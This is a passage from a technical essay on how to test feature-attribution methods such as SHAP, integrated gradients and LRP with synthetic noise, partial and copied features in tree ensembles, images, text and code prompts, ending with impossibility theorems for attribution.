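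Real forests can split the same coordinate repeatedly at different thresholds, so the two moons need a slightly different calculation. Suppose each split on a coordinate removes a fraction *r* of the impurity at its node. A split on the copy removes all of it. If *V* is the copy's expected share of the credit, then

$$V = \tfrac13 + \tfrac23(1-r)V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{1}{1+2r}$$

On moons without noise, the best first split on the horizontal coordinate removes a third of the Gini impurity (a measure of how mixed the labels are), and the best one on the vertical coordinate removes half. If later splits remove similar fractions of the remaining impurity, the copy gets between 50% and 60% of the MDI with one random column per split. With two random columns per split, the copy is available two thirds of the time, and the tree always splits on it when it is, which raises its share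 to about 80%. With all three columns available, it gets 100%.

An experimenter who expected "all" would wrongly blame the attribution method for the first two results. In a forest with one column per split, two thirds of the trees start with a coordinate, and the forest's predictions do depend on the coordinates. XGBoost can also sample columns, so the experimenter should record the setting for boosted trees too.

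Simulations in *Random Forests* (2008) show the same effects in larger tables. Raising the number of columns available at each split from 14 to 100 more than doubled the importance scores. Adding near-duplicates of an informative column steadily lowered the scores in that group, but not in proportion to the number added. With 20 near-duplicates, the highest score in the group was still about a third of the original column's score before any were added.

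There may be no correct MDI to compare these numbers with. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proves that MDI divides the variance of the output cleanly among the columns if the columns are independent and don't interact. Otherwise, he considers a column's importance "intrinsically ill-defined". An informative column cannot be independent of coordinates that also predict the label, so this problem arises in the partial and full conditions, whereas a noise column does not cause it by itself.

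### How boosting chooses between similar columns

Boosted trees can also give two similar columns very different amounts of credit. XGBoost's guide *Understand your dataset with XGBoost* explains that when two columns are identical, each tree in a random forest chooses between them independently, so each column gets about half of the credit. In boosting, later trees concentrate on the remaining errors, so one column should get all of the credit, though the guide adds that it is not always that simple in practice. In its example with 84 arthritis patients, age got 62% of the total gain, while columns that grouped the same ages by decade got about 4% combined.

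Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) propose in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that the column chosen first builds up an advantage. The first tree removes part of that column's signal from the errors, and the remaining errors make later trees slightly more likely to use the same column. Over hundreds of trees, credit would then concentrate on a column that was chosen first by chance.

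They tested this on simulated tables with 5,000 rows and 50 features in ten groups of five. The target was a weighted sum of the group averages plus noise. They varied the correlation within groups from 0 to 0.95 and repeated each setting 50 times with new data. For each method, they ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value in every repeat and measured stability, the average rank correlation between repeats.

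| What they explained | Correlation 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very large model, about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.967 | 0.938 | 0.927 |
| The best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.974 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| Average over 30 models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| Average over a varied selection of models (DASH) | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

DASH, the method Caraker and colleagues propose, trains 200 models with random settings, keeps those that predict well, selects up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their SHAP values. Retraining with new seeds worked as well here, so they conclude that the benefit comes from averaging over independently trained models, however they are chosen.

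The benefit of averaging is clear, but the evidence for the proposed cause is weaker. The large model was already less stable than DASH by 0.018 at zero correlation, almost half the gap at a correlation of 0.9. It also predicted much worse than the other models at every correlation, so some of its instability may come from being a poor model. More direct evidence comes from an experiment that varied only the number of trees. Credit within a group became more concentrated as trees were added to a single model, but not in an average of independent models with the same total number of trees.

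Caraker and colleagues' two-step example is less convincing. The target is column A plus noise, and B has a correlation of *ρ* with A. After a first step that uses A, a second step gains 1/*ρ*² times as much from A as from B, or 1.23 times when *ρ* = 0.9. But this ratio was the same before the first step, because A predicts the target better. They acknowledge that if the target depends equally on A and B, this kind of boosting alternates between them and neither column builds up an advantage. They attribute the concentration in real models to thresholds, deeper trees and column sampling.

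The stability score also barely reflects which member of a group gets the credit. If every run ranked the ten groups correctly but put the five features within each group in random order, the score would still be 0.99. The spread of credit within a group is a better measure. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation was 23% of the group's mean for the best tuned model and about 18% for the averages. A typical single model therefore divided credit unevenly but didn't give it all to one feature.

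Caraker and colleagues also report an accuracy score, but they warn that it treats equal credit for the five features in a group as the correct answer. If a model uses only one of the five, a perfectly faithful attribution can still score badly. DASH's higher accuracy therefore mostly reflects more equal sharing. The stability score doesn't depend on this assumption.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a companion paper, tries to predict how uneven the division will be. In its simplest theory, the favoured column gets 1/(1 − *ρ*²) times as many splits as any other member of its group, or 5.3 times as many with *ρ* = 0.9. In XGBoost models with trees of depth 6, the measured ratio was 1.9 with *ρ* = 0.9 and 1.65 with *ρ* = 0.3, so the theory greatly overstates the effect of correlation at this depth. For random forests, the paper argues that the ratio approaches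 1 as the number of trees grows.

### Training several models

In the Gaussian problem with *d* = 2, the two columns have an overall correlation of only 0.5, because they share the label but not the noise. At that correlation, the best tuned model in the first-mover study was almost as stable as the averages, so first-mover bias is probably a small problem for a moderately informative column and a larger one for near-copies.

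A single trained model is a poor basis for testing a partly informative feature. When Caraker and colleagues crossed seven data samples with seven model seeds at a correlation of 0.9, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in single-model credits and the data for 38%, so retraining on the same rows changed the credits about as much as collecting new rows. With a target that included squares, products and waves, the stability of the best tuned model at the same correlation fell to 0.81, compared with 0.86 for averaging over seeds and 0.89 for DASH. The two moons dataset also requires a nonlinear model.

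The variation can be much larger in real data. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, where 21 pairs of features had correlations above 0.9, the stability of the best tuned model was 0.38. Choosing the best of 200 models instead of 30 reduced it to 0.34, since many different models predicted almost equally well. DASH reached 0.93. The data split stayed the same in these runs, so all the variation came from training and selecting the models.

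The companion paper gives a formula for the minimum number of models needed to rank two features: 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the difference between their average credits and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. This minimum leaves about a 5% chance of the wrong order. A difference of a third of a standard deviation requires 25 models. Caraker and colleagues also state that 25 models reduce ranking reversals below 1%, but this requires a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. If two columns are equally important, no number of models will produce a meaningful order, and the experimenter should report a tie.

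Averaging doesn't necessarily bring the credit closer to what an ideal model would give. Caraker and colleagues ran one simulation that resembles the partial condition. The target depended on one column, and a second column was a noisy version of the first. The best model ignores the second column, so that column's marginal credit should be zero. At a correlation of 0.9, the second column got 6.8% of the credit in the best tuned model, 7.4% in the average over seeds and 8.9% with DASH. At 0.95, its share with DASH rose to 17%. Each tree in the DASH models uses at most half of the columns, which here presumably means one of the two, so many trees could use only the noisy version.

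An experimenter should therefore keep each model's result as well as the average. A reasonable design is to train 25 models for each of several values of *d*, as researchers have done using bird photographs with varying signal strengths, and compute the credit share in each model. If the shares for one value of *d* have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, their average has a standard error of 1 point, which is precise enough to compare with the reference curve.

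Comparing models provides a second test, which doesn't depend on the curve. Suppose the added column gets 20% of the credit in one model and 35% in another. If replacing the column's values also changes the second model's outputs more, the attribution method has detected a real difference between the models. If both models depend on the column equally, the difference in credit needs another explanation, such as the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP responding to the order of the splits.

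## The same test on images, text and code

In a photograph, the nuisance feature is a patch of pixels, and in a text it is a word or sentence. Researchers have run such tests on neural networks since at least 2019, and attribution methods have often done badly.

The test has to compare a patch's credit share with its size. If a patch covers 40% of a picture, a method that spreads credit evenly gives it 40% of the credit. Dividing the patch's credit share by its share of the input gives a ratio of 1 for an even spread and more than 1 when the method favours the patch.

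### Pasted dogs and painted skies

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted cut-out objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 pictures for each pairing of ten objects and ten scenes, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy from 91% to 10%, chance level, and slightly raised the scene network's accuracy. An attribution method should therefore give the objects more credit in the object network than in the scene network.

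They also varied how informative a dog was. For ten more scene networks, they put a dog in every picture of one scene, of two scenes, and so on up to all ten. A dog's presence leaves only one possible scene in the first network and rules out none in the last. Removing the dog from bamboo forest pictures lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points when dogs appeared in up to six scenes, and by at most 2 points when they appeared in more. Reliance on the dog dropped in one step instead of declining gradually.

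Grad-CAM, which maps where a network's last convolutional layer responds to a class, assigned credit that closely followed this drop. Guided backpropagation, which uses a modified gradient, assigned credit that hardly changed, and the dog's outline stayed visible in its maps for every network.

In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted a dog-shaped patch until adding it to a picture left the network's output almost unchanged. In over 80% of pictures, most methods still gave the patch much more credit than the pixels it replaced. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions. Yang and Kim suspect that methods such as integrated gradients, which multiply by the pixel values, respond to the patch because it is visible.

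In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. Their network was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone, so they treated the background as what the attribution maps should highlight. They tested 15 attribution methods and scored each map by its visual similarity to two ideal maps, with 1 meaning identical.

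The first ideal map put all the credit on the background. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the second map, but the researchers built that map from each method's own credit for the same background without the animal. A method can score well against the second map by crediting the same background the same way twice, even if its attributions don't reflect what the network does.

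Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these pictures can also recognise the animals alone, so a method that credits a dog may be correct. They make a similar objection to Yang and Kim's work, because a network that names scenes could ignore the dog and use the scene. This objection is less convincing, since Yang and Kim's networks lost accuracy without an informative dog. But those networks never saw a bamboo forest without a dog during training, so part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar picture.

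Zhou and colleagues also point out that a network can use the *absence* of an artefact. Suppose a watermark at the top of an image marks one class and one at the bottom marks the other. A network can recognise the second class by the bare strip at the top, and if it does, crediting that strip is correct. They say that both earlier tests often overlook this, so in their experiments they count credit anywhere the artefact could have appeared.

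### An artefact the network has to use

For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 online pictures of each of several easily confused bird species. They assigned the labels at random, which is label reassignment with *r* = 0.5, and added an artefact to every picture in one class. The artefact was a blurred border, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noise or a small watermark. They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy on test pictures. With random labels, a network could reach that accuracy only by using the artefact, so an attribution method should assign nearly all the credit to the artefact's region.

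No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of the credit on a region covering 40% of the picture, a ratio of 1.7. The highest possible ratio for such a region is 2.5. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence decided the class.

SHAP gave the watermark more credit as the network became more accurate during training, as it should. For most other combinations of method and artefact, the trend was slight or erratic. SHAP also gave larger watermarks more credit than smaller ones, even though the networks had to rely on watermarks of either size. This is a practical weakness because people most need attributions for artefacts they can't easily see.

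Zhou and colleagues also trained networks on labels that still partly followed the species. The minimum credit share of 1.5 − *r* given earlier is a special case of their bound for a network with accuracy *p*. The network keeps that accuracy when only the artefact *M* is known, because the artefact determines the new label. Its accuracy *a*(*O*) with only the original picture *O* is at most *r*, and with nothing known it is 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives

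$$v(M) = \tfrac12\,(p - 0.5) + \tfrac12\,\bigl(p - a(O)\bigr), \qquad v(O) = \tfrac12\,\bigl(a(O) - 0.5\bigr)$$

The two values sum to *p* − 0.5, so the artefact's share is

$$\frac{v(M)}{v(M)+v(O)} = 1 - \frac{a(O)-0.5}{2p-1} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{r-0.5}{2p-1}$$

A perfect network has *p* = 1, so the minimum is 1.5 − *r*, which is 80% when *r* = 0.7. If *p* is 0.95 instead, the minimum falls to 78%.

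This minimum is lenient. To calculate *a*(*O*), Zhou and colleagues imagine two pictures with the same original content and compare the network's prediction for one with the new label of the other. A perfect network predicts the first picture's new label. With *r* = 0.7, the two new labels agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so *a*(*O*) is at most 0.58 and the artefact's share is at least 92%. A method that gave the artefact 80% would pass their test, even though their definition implies a share of at least 92%.

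The researchers trained 120 networks with *r* between 0.5 and 1, all with over 95% accuracy. The credit SHAP gave the watermark fell clearly as *r* rose. The gradient's credit for the watermark also followed the predicted range, but only on pictures that contained the watermark. No method showed this trend for the other four artefacts, including SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values. But SHAP approximates them for the network's output, while the bound concerns accuracy, so a departure from the bound does not necessarily mean that SHAP approximates them badly. This explanation is weaker at *r* = 0.5, because the picture behind the artefact cannot help an accurate network at all.

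### Decisive words

Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment on 12,000 beer reviews. They again assigned random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network read the words in sequence and used attention, a set of weights that determines how much each position contributes to the final decision. Many people interpret each weight as the word's credit for that decision.

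The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. They made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, a ratio of 1.1. Their share of the attention averaged 10.3% over eleven training runs. When the researchers made the articles informative in only one half of each review, attention varied widely between runs and sometimes favoured the uninformative articles too.

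A likely explanation is that the network mixes information from neighbouring words into the representation at each position before it computes attention. Attention to "beer" in "the beer" can therefore include information from "the". The weights may correctly describe which positions the network combines but still be useless for crediting individual words.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. Most of these models found the articles almost perfectly. But when some articles were uninformative, the models sometimes selected those and missed informative ones. This was worse in a version trained by reinforcement learning.

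In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues tested methods that assign credit directly to words. They inserted made-up words into film reviews and Wikipedia comments and let those words determine the label. The label depended on a single word in some versions, and on two words together or their order in others. They also put single made-up words into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the two-word cases wouldn't look unusual.

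Two checks confirmed that the inserted words mattered. Networks trained with the insertions were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts containing them, while networks trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The checks covered BERT (a pretrained language model) and an older type of network that reads words in sequence.

The results depended heavily on settings that a user might overlook. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers, so a method has to combine the credit for each number into one score for the word. A method can also be applied to either the model's raw score or its probability, and some methods need a reference input. Bastings and colleagues found that some of the most popular settings did poorly even with simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Attention's poor result therefore doesn't mean that attribution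 on text always fails.

### One watermark with three roles

In the main bird experiment, the artefact always determined the label. Clark and colleagues instead kept the same watermark throughout and varied how it related to the class. They were responding to a well-known 2019 result, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to find that a classifier relied on a photographer's watermark to recognise horses. LRP passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs. Clark and colleagues wanted to know whether LRP would also have highlighted a watermark that the classifier did not rely on.

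The experiment used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each have it, and in the third, none do. The fall in AUC reported earlier shows that networks trained on the first dataset used the watermark.

For the attribution test, the researchers made two versions of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and applied attribution methods to both. They tried five methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), and deconvolution, another modified gradient method. For comparison, they ran an edge filter, which highlights sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

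Their score is the ratio used above, the average credit of a watermark pixel divided by the average credit of all pixels. The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so multiplying the ratio by 0.12 gives the watermark's share of the credit. The table gives this share for integrated gradients, averaged over cats and dogs.

| Watermark in the training pictures | Credit share with watermark in the test picture | Credit share without it |
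|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 22% | 13% |
| half of each | 20% | 13% |
| none | 29% | 14% |
| edge filter, no network | 20% | 13% |

The watermark's presence in the test picture affected the score much more than its role in training did. Clark and colleagues measured both effects with R², the fraction of the variation in the score that a factor explains. Presence explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative or evenly distributed in training explained 2% or 3%. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more credit when it had been informative, but nobody could reliably tell from one picture whether the network had been trained that way.

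Attribution methods gave the watermark the most credit in networks trained without it. When Clark and colleagues included these networks, the training data explained between 8% and 31% of the variation in credit. The watermark's novelty therefore mattered more than its informativeness, although the researchers consider visual salience the main cause of the credit it received. Moving the watermark to a random position in each picture gave similar results.

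### Why would an uninformative watermark get credit?

Some of the credit given to the watermark may be correct. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean pictures, 0.87 when half of each class had the watermark, and 0.85 when it was mostly on dogs. The watermark therefore changed their outputs, apparently towards "cat", since the AUC was lowest when it was mostly on dogs. A method that describes what the model uses should give the watermark some credit even for these networks.

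This explanation works less well for the networks trained with the watermark on half of each class. Their AUC stayed at about 0.89 on all three test sets, so the watermark didn't consistently shift their outputs towards either class. It could still have changed individual outputs, or acted as a suppressor that helped the network detect the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues had both versions of every test picture and could have measured how much the watermark changed each output, but they report only the AUCs.

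Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did include a check of this kind. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as the artefact. They added the artefact to pictures that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class the artefact was meant to indicate. They called the network spurious if over 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and artefact.

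The attribution methods could still wrongly indicate that a normal network relied on the artefact. This supports Clark and colleagues' conclusion, because these networks had passed a test for not using it. But the test only counts switches between classes, so the artefact could have changed a network's scores without changing its answer. The methods were also better at detecting a tag or stripes than a blurred background, even when the researchers knew which artefact to look for.

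The reference input is another part of the explanation. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's distance from the reference by the average gradient along the path from the reference to the input. The usual reference is all zeros, which is a black picture here, so black pixels always get zero credit, while bright pixels like those in the watermark can get a lot.

Clark and colleagues tested this by reversing the colour code, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and retraining the networks. The pictures looked the same and the AUCs barely changed. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark region less credit when the watermark was present, and so did integrated gradients for the networks trained on images with watermarks. The edge filter gives the same result under either code, so the researchers concluded that these methods respond more to raw pixel values than to edges.

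Reversing the code also turned the reference from black to white, which made the bright watermark more similar to it. For integrated gradients at least, one would therefore expect the change of reference to reverse the result, and a reference made of other photographs might reduce the problem. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more credit after the code was reversed. Deconvolution doesn't multiply by pixel values, which may explain its behaviour, but the change of reference doesn't explain the LRP-αβ result.

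A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. In one training set they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In another they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter, and in a third they left both classes unchanged. Networks trained on the first set relied heavily on lightness, with an AUC of 0.97 that fell to 0.64 on the balanced set.

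Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more credit in bright pictures than in dark ones, whatever the network had learned. With deconvolution, the credit for lightness did not depend on the picture's brightness in the balanced and unchanged conditions, but it rose for both dark and bright pictures when lightness had indicated the class. This is the desired pattern, although deconvolution had failed the watermark test, as had the other four methods.

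The score may also hide differences between networks. Clark and colleagues summed the absolute credit of every pixel, so positive and negative credits could not cancel. A network that used the watermark perfectly would raise the log-odds of "dog" by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.4, when a watermark was present. The signed credits of the watermark pixels might add up to a clear increase for "dog" in such a network and to almost nothing in a balanced one, even if their absolute values were similar.

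Zhang and colleagues found this mixing of signs in one of their hand-written networks, which counts pixels of given colours. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the right pixels but gave positive credit to some and negative credit to others nearby with similar colours. Anyone repeating the watermark experiment should therefore report both the signed and absolute totals for the region.

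Clark and colleagues tested one type of small convolutional network and left the methods at their default settings because, they argue, tuning a method requires knowing the right answer, and users of real data don't know it. They also did not control the cats and dogs, so they can't rule out that the animals got as much credit as the watermark or more. They used only one strength of association, 80% against 20%. A series from 50% to 100% would show whether the credit changes as the association gets stronger.

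### Irrelevant sentences in prompts for code

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied the noise condition to language models that write or summarise code. Their method, FeatureSHAP, divides a prompt into meaningful parts, such as sentences or program statements. It removes different combinations of parts, reruns the model and measures how similar each new output is to the original. The Shapley formula turns these similarities into credit for each part.

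To test it, they inserted an irrelevant part into each prompt, either a nonsense sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar, or a part from another prompt in the same collection. They kept a prompt only if the model's output stayed the same, character for character. They tested three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4.1-nano.

| Inserted part | Task | FeatureSHAP | Random credit | Another language model's guess |
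|---|---|---|---|---|
| nonsense sentence | writing code | 1.0–2.9% | 16–18% | – |
| nonsense sentence | summarising code | 1.7–4.9% | 17–19% | – |
| part of another prompt | writing code | 0.9–2.5% | 15–17% | 1.4–2.8% |
| part of another prompt | summarising code | 1.7–3.5% | 16–19% | 2.2–3.1% |

The figures are average credit shares, and each range covers the four models. FeatureSHAP's median share was zero in every case. Random credit gives every part an equal share on average, so 17% corresponds to about six parts per prompt. FeatureSHAP's average share is between about 0.06 and 0.3 times an even split, far below the ratios for watermarks.

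The filter makes this test easier. It kept at most 395 of the 1,140 prompts for writing code, and only 54 for GPT-4.1-nano when the inserted text was parts of other prompts. Vitale and colleagues had dropped some of the other prompts for having too many parts, but in most of those left, the inserted text changed the output. Those prompts would have been a harder test, because the irrelevant text would deserve some credit, and one could check whether the credit matched the size of the change.

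The filter also guarantees that adding the inserted part to all the others doesn't change the output, so one term in the part's Shapley value is always zero. The part may still change the output when other parts are missing, so a small positive credit can be correct.

Vitale and colleagues mention exact values over all combinations, but also say they set the sampling ratio for combinations to zero. If that setting left only comparisons with a single part missing, the filter would almost guarantee a low score.

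In the last column of the table, GPT-5-mini guessed how important each part was from the prompt, the output and the list of parts. It had no data on how the output changed when a part was missing, yet its average was lower than FeatureSHAP's in three of the eight comparisons. Vitale and colleagues note that a language model can recognise an out-of-place sentence from its content. Similarly, an edge filter scored high on the watermark without using a network. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a method measures what the model does.

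They didn't insert any parts known to matter, so there is no partial or full condition. Instead, they asked 37 people, mostly students and researchers, to rate six explanations. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both accuracy and usefulness, but the participants had no way to know what the model had relied on.

### Comparison with trees

The table puts the main results on the same scale. For the code prompts, an even split among the parts stands in for size.

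| Test and method | What the feature revealed | Share of input | Credit share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, SHAP on birds | everything | 40% | 69% | 1.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues, attention on reviews | everything | 7.9% | 8.6% | 1.1 |
| Clark and colleagues, integrated gradients | something | 12% | 22% | 1.8 |
| Clark and colleagues, integrated gradients | nothing | 12% | 20% | 1.7 |
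| Vitale and colleagues, FeatureSHAP, 7B model writing code | nothing | 16% | 2.1% | 0.1 |

A decisive artefact and a useless watermark both have a ratio of 1.7, though the comparison is rough because the methods, networks and pictures differ. Interventional TreeSHAP should not produce a similar match on the two moons data, where it gives no credit to an unused noise column and all the credit to a copy of the target when the trees use only that copy.

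The model accounts for part of the difference. A tree ensemble can ignore a column completely, but a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in a picture. A watermark absent from the training data still activates filters learned from fur and grass, and some of that activation reaches the output. Neural networks as such are probably not the main problem, though. On the linear task in Katakam's tabular benchmark, SHAP's ratio for the noise columns was about 0.2, closer to the code prompts than to the watermark.

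**The input** matters because an image artefact such as a watermark changes pixels that may have shown part of a dog, while a noise column leaves the other columns unchanged. Pictures also have many more inputs. Each of Clark and colleagues' pictures has 49,152 colour values, and if each irrelevant value gets a little positive or negative credit, the absolute amounts add up to a large share of the total. Noise columns in a wide table have the same problem, but the two-moons table has only one noise column.

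The attribution method partly explains the effect of reversing the colour code. If someone multiplied a column by −1 and retrained a tree ensemble, the trees would normally make the same splits in mirror image. Interventional TreeSHAP would then give the same credits, because it compares each row with other rows of data. A path method with a reference of zeros could give different credits, even for the trees. The method can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues used other photographs as SHAP's references and still found 31% of the credit outside the decisive region.

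FeatureSHAP avoids the build-up of many small credits by treating a whole sentence as one feature. An experimenter could do the same with pictures by making the watermark region one player in the Shapley calculation and the rest of the picture the other. When the watermark is treated as unknown, the experimenter would fill in its region from other pictures. This setup would require evaluating only four combinations, and the watermark's credit could be compared directly with that of an added column.

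## What a pass or a failure establishes

If a noise column gets 8% of the credit in a two-moons test, the attribution method may be at fault, but it's also possible that the trees actually depend on the column, that the experimenter expected the wrong number, or that the result is due to chance. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes part of this difficulty. A poor score often leaves it unclear whether the explanation or the model is at fault. This applies to tests on synthetic data with a known formula as well as to tests that remove highly ranked features.

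### Finding the cause of a failure

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| attribution method or software | explain hand-written trees that never split on the column | the column gets credit |
| model | replace the column's values on held-out rows | the outputs move about as much as the credit implies |
| expectation | calculate the exact credit for the chosen value function | the method matches the calculation but not the prediction |
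| too few runs | repeat with new data and new seeds | the failure turns up in only a few runs |

With three columns, the expectation is easy to check because computing the exact credits takes only eight values of *v*. If the software gives the same credits, it worked as intended, and any failure comes from a wrong expectation. For example, someone who expects a copy of the target to get all the credit will wrongly conclude that conditional Shapley values failed whenever another column also reveals the target.

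This problem remains even with an interpretable model. Akhavan Rahnama prefers tests on such models, for example logistic regression, because the true credit comes from the model itself. For a column with weight 2 and value 3, the proposed true credit is the product, 6. The marginal Shapley value is the weight times the value minus the column's average, so it is 0 if the average is also 3. Both numbers describe the model correctly but use different reference points, so a low match between them would not be evidence against SHAP.

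The test can also miss two faults that offset each other. If the trees rely heavily on a noise column and the method gives it too little credit, the column's share of the credit may look fine. Replacing the column's values is therefore worthwhile after a pass as well as after a failure.

### How far a pass reaches

A pass shows that one method, with one group of settings, worked for one class of model, one kind of column and one level of informativeness. If a method passes its only run, its true failure rate could still be as high as 95%, at the 95% confidence level. Passing all of 25 runs lowers that limit to 11%.

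These limits apply only to further runs of the same test. They don't cover trees that grow until every leaf is pure, a column with three categories, or a column so weak that boosting stops before using it. A method that passes with pure noise, an equal mixture and a perfect copy could still miss a column with an AUC of 0.55, which is closer to what an auditor is likely to face.

### A score that passes without the model

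A method can pass all three conditions without using the model. For example, it could score each column by *r*²/(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the column's correlation with the target. This score is zero for an uncorrelated column and grows without limit as the column approaches a copy of the target. The scores below are for moons without coordinate noise, where the partial column is the average of a 0/1 label and standard normal noise.

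| | Noise | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal coordinate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Vertical coordinate | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Third column | about 0 | 0.25 | unlimited |
| Share of the third column | about 0% | 11% | 100% |

This is exactly the "none, some, all" pattern. The plain absolute correlation does nearly as well, giving the third column about 0%, 25% and 42% and ranking the copy first. Multiplying each score by how far a row's value lies from the column's average would also produce a separate credit for every point, which could then be plotted.

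A test with only one model per dataset can't distinguish a method that describes the model from one that describes the data. The experimenter can separate the two by keeping the data and changing the model. In the full condition, trees hand-written to split only on the coordinates ignore the copy. Interventional TreeSHAP then gives the copy zero credit, while the correlation score still gives it 100%.

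In published benchmarks too, methods that don't use the network can outscore attribution methods. In *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of synthetic image tasks with known answers, edge filters did so when the object to find could appear anywhere in the picture. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* introduced PatternLocal and tested it on the same benchmark. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on two tasks, but two edge filters matched or beat it when the shapes varied in position and had a correlated background. The shapes have sharp outlines, so a filter can find them easily. A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an attribution method is right about the network, though these results don't show that the methods tested were wrong about it.

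### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study what a method's output can show about a model, rather than what a test can show about a method. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, they prove that the output of many common methods shows nothing about the model in the worst case.

Their theorems cover every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits for a row sum to the model's output for that row minus its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each column, each column gets the credit it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions. The proofs don't cover conditional SHAP, although the researchers expect similar results for it.

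The task is to decide from the credits whether a model responds to a feature near a given row. In their definition of a spurious feature, the model is insensitive if raising the feature by up to δ, with everything else fixed, leaves the output unchanged. It is sensitive if the output changes by at least ε somewhere in that range. (The printed formula measures the output's distance from zero instead of from its value at the row, so it matches this description only when that value is zero.)

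A user looks at the credits and declares the model sensitive or insensitive, perhaps with some randomness. Specificity is the probability of correctly declaring an insensitive model insensitive, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly declaring a sensitive model sensitive. Both are for the *worst* model of each kind. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

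A coin flip, which has 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit.

The theorem requires two conditions. First, the feature must take a continuous range of values around the row, and some of the baseline must lie within that range but outside the interval of interest. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour being considered inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

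A model with one column is enough to show why the theorem holds. Suppose the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1, the row is at 0, and the interval of interest runs from −0.2 to 0.2. With one column, completeness alone fixes the credit, which is the output at 0 minus the average output. Each of the four models below outputs 0 at the row.

| Inside the interval | Outside the interval | Average output | Credit |
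|---|---|---|---|
| flat at 0 | stays at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| flat at 0 | falls on both sides with slope 3.125 | −1 | 1 |
| rises with slope 1 | keeps rising with slope 1 | 0 | 0 |
| rises with slope 1 | the same line, minus 3.125 times the distance from the interval | −1 | 1 |

A credit of 0 is consistent with both a flat model and a rising one, and so is a credit of 1. Changing the model's slope outside the interval can set the credit to any number without changing how the model behaves near the row.

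For data with more than one column, Bilodeau and colleagues build models that depend only on the feature in question. Linearity reduces the problem to the one-column case, so for any pair of behaviours there is a sensitive model and an insensitive model with identical credits. If the user declares "sensitive" with probability *h* after seeing those credits, sensitivity is at most *h* and specificity at most 1 − *h*, so their sum is at most 1.

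### What the theorems leave open

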